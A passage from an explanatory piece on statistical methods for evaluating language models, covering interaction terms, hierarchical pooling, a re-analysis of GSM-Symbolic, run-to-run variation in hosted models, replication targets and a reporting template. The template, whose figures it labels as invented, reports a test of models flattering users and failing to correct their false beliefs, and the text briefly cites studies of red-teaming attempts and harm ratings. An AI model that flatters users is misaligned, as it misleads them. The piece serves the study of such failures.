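*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses this approach for harm ratings of responses from eight model releases, with random terms for prompts and participants. Text-only prompts increased the log-odds of a more harmful rating by 2.10 compared with multimodal prompts (text with other media, such as images), which multiplies the odds by about 8. The interaction for GPT-5 was −2.15. If 2.10 is the effect in the reference model, GPT-4o, as it would be under the usual setup, then the effect in GPT-5 is 2.10 − 2.15 = −0.05, which is close to zero. A reader who saw only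 the −2.15 could conclude that text-only prompts make GPT-5 much safer. Reporting the effect in each model alongside the coefficients would prevent that mistake.

An analysis without an interaction between model and condition assumes that the condition has the same effect in every model. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to distressed and delusional users, includes random terms for conversations and simulated users, since several turns come from each conversation. It also allows each chatbot its own overall level. But its equations have no interaction between the chatbot and the user's delusions, so they estimate the average effect of those delusions across chatbots and can't show which chatbots react differently.

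Hierarchical models can also share information between language models. Suppose a system prompt lowers one model's measured failure rate by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, while the average reduction across models is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The two sources of information are equally precise, so the combined estimate for that model is 15 points. This reduces the influence of chance results, but it also understates the effect in a model that is a true exception. The method works poorly with only three or four language models, because they provide little information about how much effects vary.

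The UK AI Security Institute has developed tools for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version for tests with several levels of grouping, and the accompanying software applies it to logs from Inspect, an evaluation framework. The Institute's *LLM judges on trial* extends the idea to LLM judges, so that one analysis can both assess a judge's reliability and answer the main research question.

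An analysis can also account for the instructions that testers receive, which may matter enough that a report should include them in full. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analysed 20,812 attempts to make five models misbehave and concluded that instructions matter nearly as much as the target model. The evidence is less clear than this suggests, because the variance of the predicted success rates was already 0.228 when the analysis allowed for neither the target model nor the template and topic of the instructions. It was 0.243 when the analysis allowed for the template and topic, and 0.293 when it allowed for the target model.

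### A re-test of GSM-Symbolic

A well-known claim about mathematical reasoning shows how much the analysis can change a conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, made 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems by changing names and numbers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the variants, and the study suggested that they lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Their analysis gave each problem its own difficulty, and they calculated intervals by resampling whole problems along with their variants. The drop was significant in 8 of the 20 models, but after a correction for running 20 tests, only in phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%.

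Accuracy nevertheless fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because every model answered the same 100 original problems, which may be easier than their variants. The lack of a significant result for 12 models also does not show that they were unaffected. Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points and its instruction-tuned version lost 7.1, yet only the first drop was significant. Długosz and colleagues analysed each model separately, but a joint analysis could have estimated the average drop and how much it varied between models.

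They also found a confound, a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result. The variants tended to contain larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder. After they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. These are the odds ratios for a correct answer, where 1 means no effect:

| Model | Before allowing for larger numbers | After |
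|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Larger numbers account for about half of the log-odds shift in Phi-3.5-mini but less than a fifth in Gemma 2B, whose result was already close to the significance threshold. The confound therefore explains the significant result in half of the models that had one, but in most of them it accounts for less than half of the effect.

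The wording of the worked examples in the prompt also mattered. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of four alternative formats. When phi-2 wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to a computer, its 20-point drop became a nonsignificant change of +3.6 or −2.2 points, depending on the format. This suggests that phi-2 struggled more with arithmetic than with reasoning. The re-analysis shows that several effects produced the contrast that the original study attributed to one. It doesn't cover newer or larger models, or show that the models it covers reason well.

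### Why exact repeats are difficult

Długosz and colleagues often got different accuracies from the original study, even though they used models with the same names. They suspect the downloadable files had changed, since the original study didn't record exact versions. Small differences in formatting, such as a trailing space in the prompt, might also have contributed. Their own paper lists each model's commit ID, which identifies one exact version of the files.

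Results from hosted models are harder to repeat. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. Accuracy still varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On 100 college maths questions, GPT-4o had a median accuracy of 69%. It answered 44 questions correctly in every run, another 44 in only some runs, and the remaining 12 in none.

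The variation probably comes from how providers host the models. They process many users' requests together to save time, which can slightly change the calculations. Atil and colleagues couldn't check this from outside, but Llama 3 8B gave identical results every time they ran it on their own hardware without such optimisations. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the amount of variation may differ today. Longer responses varied more, which suggests that conversations and agent tasks could be less repeatable than multiple-choice questions.

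Atil and colleagues recommend publishing the highest and lowest scores across runs. Reports should also state the number of runs, because the gap between these scores tends to grow as runs are added.

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, or retire it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Evaluators can prepare for this by publishing every response and verdict, so that others can at least judge the responses again. They can also include a model with downloadable weights in the test. If a later team gets the same failure rate from that model, the team's set-up is probably close to the original, and a different rate from the hosted model is more likely to reflect a change in the hosted model itself.

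### What a replication should match

The target for a replication depends on what the second team can reuse:

| What the second team has | What it should try to match |
|---|---|
| The original responses and verdicts | The counts and calculations, exactly |
| The same weights, prompts, settings and judge | The failure rate, within sampling error |
| The same version of a hosted model | The failure rate, within sampling error and variation between runs |
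| Another model, or new prompts | The direction of the effect, and perhaps its size on a stated scale |

When a second team's base rate differs from the first team's, the second team can check whether the risk ratio or the log-odds shift is similar, but only if the original report gives the base rate.

When the GSM-Symbolic tests were repeated, the direction of the accuracy drop on the variants and its average across models replicated much better than its size in any one model. Several of the original figures are the same for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which may be a copying error. Among the ten models without such duplicates, the drop had the same direction in nine, and its average was 6.6 points in the original study and 5.9 in the repeat. For individual models, the size of the drop differed between the two studies by an average of 3 points, which is large for an effect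 of about 6 points. Accuracy on the original problems differed by an average of 5 points.

It is better to judge replication by testing the difference between the two results. Checking whether the second is significant by itself is a poor test, as it is when comparing effects in two models. Even when two studies of the same size differ only in their sample of prompts, the second estimate falls within the first one's 95% interval about 83% of the time.

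### A reporting template

The table shows a report of the flattery test on two models, and all its numbers are invented. The treatment is the system prompt that tells the model to correct users' mistakes.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hosted, release of 14 August 2026, provider's filters on | Downloaded weights, commit 3f9a71c, no filters |
| Test dates | 14–15 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
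| Prompts | 400, each about a different false belief | The same 400 |
| Settings | Temperature 1, limit of 1,000 tokens, one response per prompt | The same |
| Failures in the control condition (base rate) | 80 of 400 (20.0%) | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |
| Failures with the treatment | 48 of 400 (12.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Prompts failing in both conditions / control only / treatment only / neither | 36 / 44 / 12 / 308 | 12 / 20 / 8 / 360 |
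| Risk difference, with 95% interval | −8.0 points (−11.6 to −4.4) | −3.0 points (−5.6 to −0.4) |
| Log-odds shift, with 95% interval | −0.61 (−0.88 to −0.33) | −0.50 (−0.94 to −0.07) |
| Real failures that the judge caught | 45 of 50 | 18 of 20 |
| Acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged | 3 of 150 | 6 of 200 |
| Incoherent responses, control / treatment | 1.0% / 1.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Control failures in two repeat runs | 77 and 84 | 30 and 35 |

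An accompanying file should contain the prompts, both system prompts, the judge's version and instructions, and all the responses. If the prompts came in groups, the table would also need the number of groups and intervals that account for the grouping. For a test with an auditor, the settings should include the auditor's version and the maximum number of turns. In the study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, filtering with forecasts gave the smallest increase in concerning behaviour in audits of up to 30 turns, but showed no advantage in audits of up to 10.

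With this much detail, a reader can see how far the conclusions depend on the analysis. The system prompt seems to affect J much more than K in percentage points, but the log-odds shifts are similar. After correction for the judge's errors, the system prompt lowers the failure rate from 20.5% to 11.4% in J and from 5.7% to 2.3% in K. The log-odds shifts become −0.70 and −0.95, so K now looks more affected on that scale. The correction is very rough, because six false alarms in 200 responses are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 6%. The measured rates fell in both models, but the data don't show which model the system prompt affects more.

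Published guidance covers only some of these items. The author checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, includes an item on error bars, which *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces. According to this item, authors should explain what variation the error bars represent, the calculation method and its assumptions, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, the simple formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 0.7% for one failure in 400 prompts. The Wilson interval, which suits low rates better, runs from 0.04% to 1.4%.

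Miller's suggested tables add the number of prompts, the number of groups, and the paired differences with their intervals and correlations. Atil and colleagues add the range across runs. None of this guidance includes the judge's error rates on each model or the share of incoherent responses, although both can change which model looks safer.
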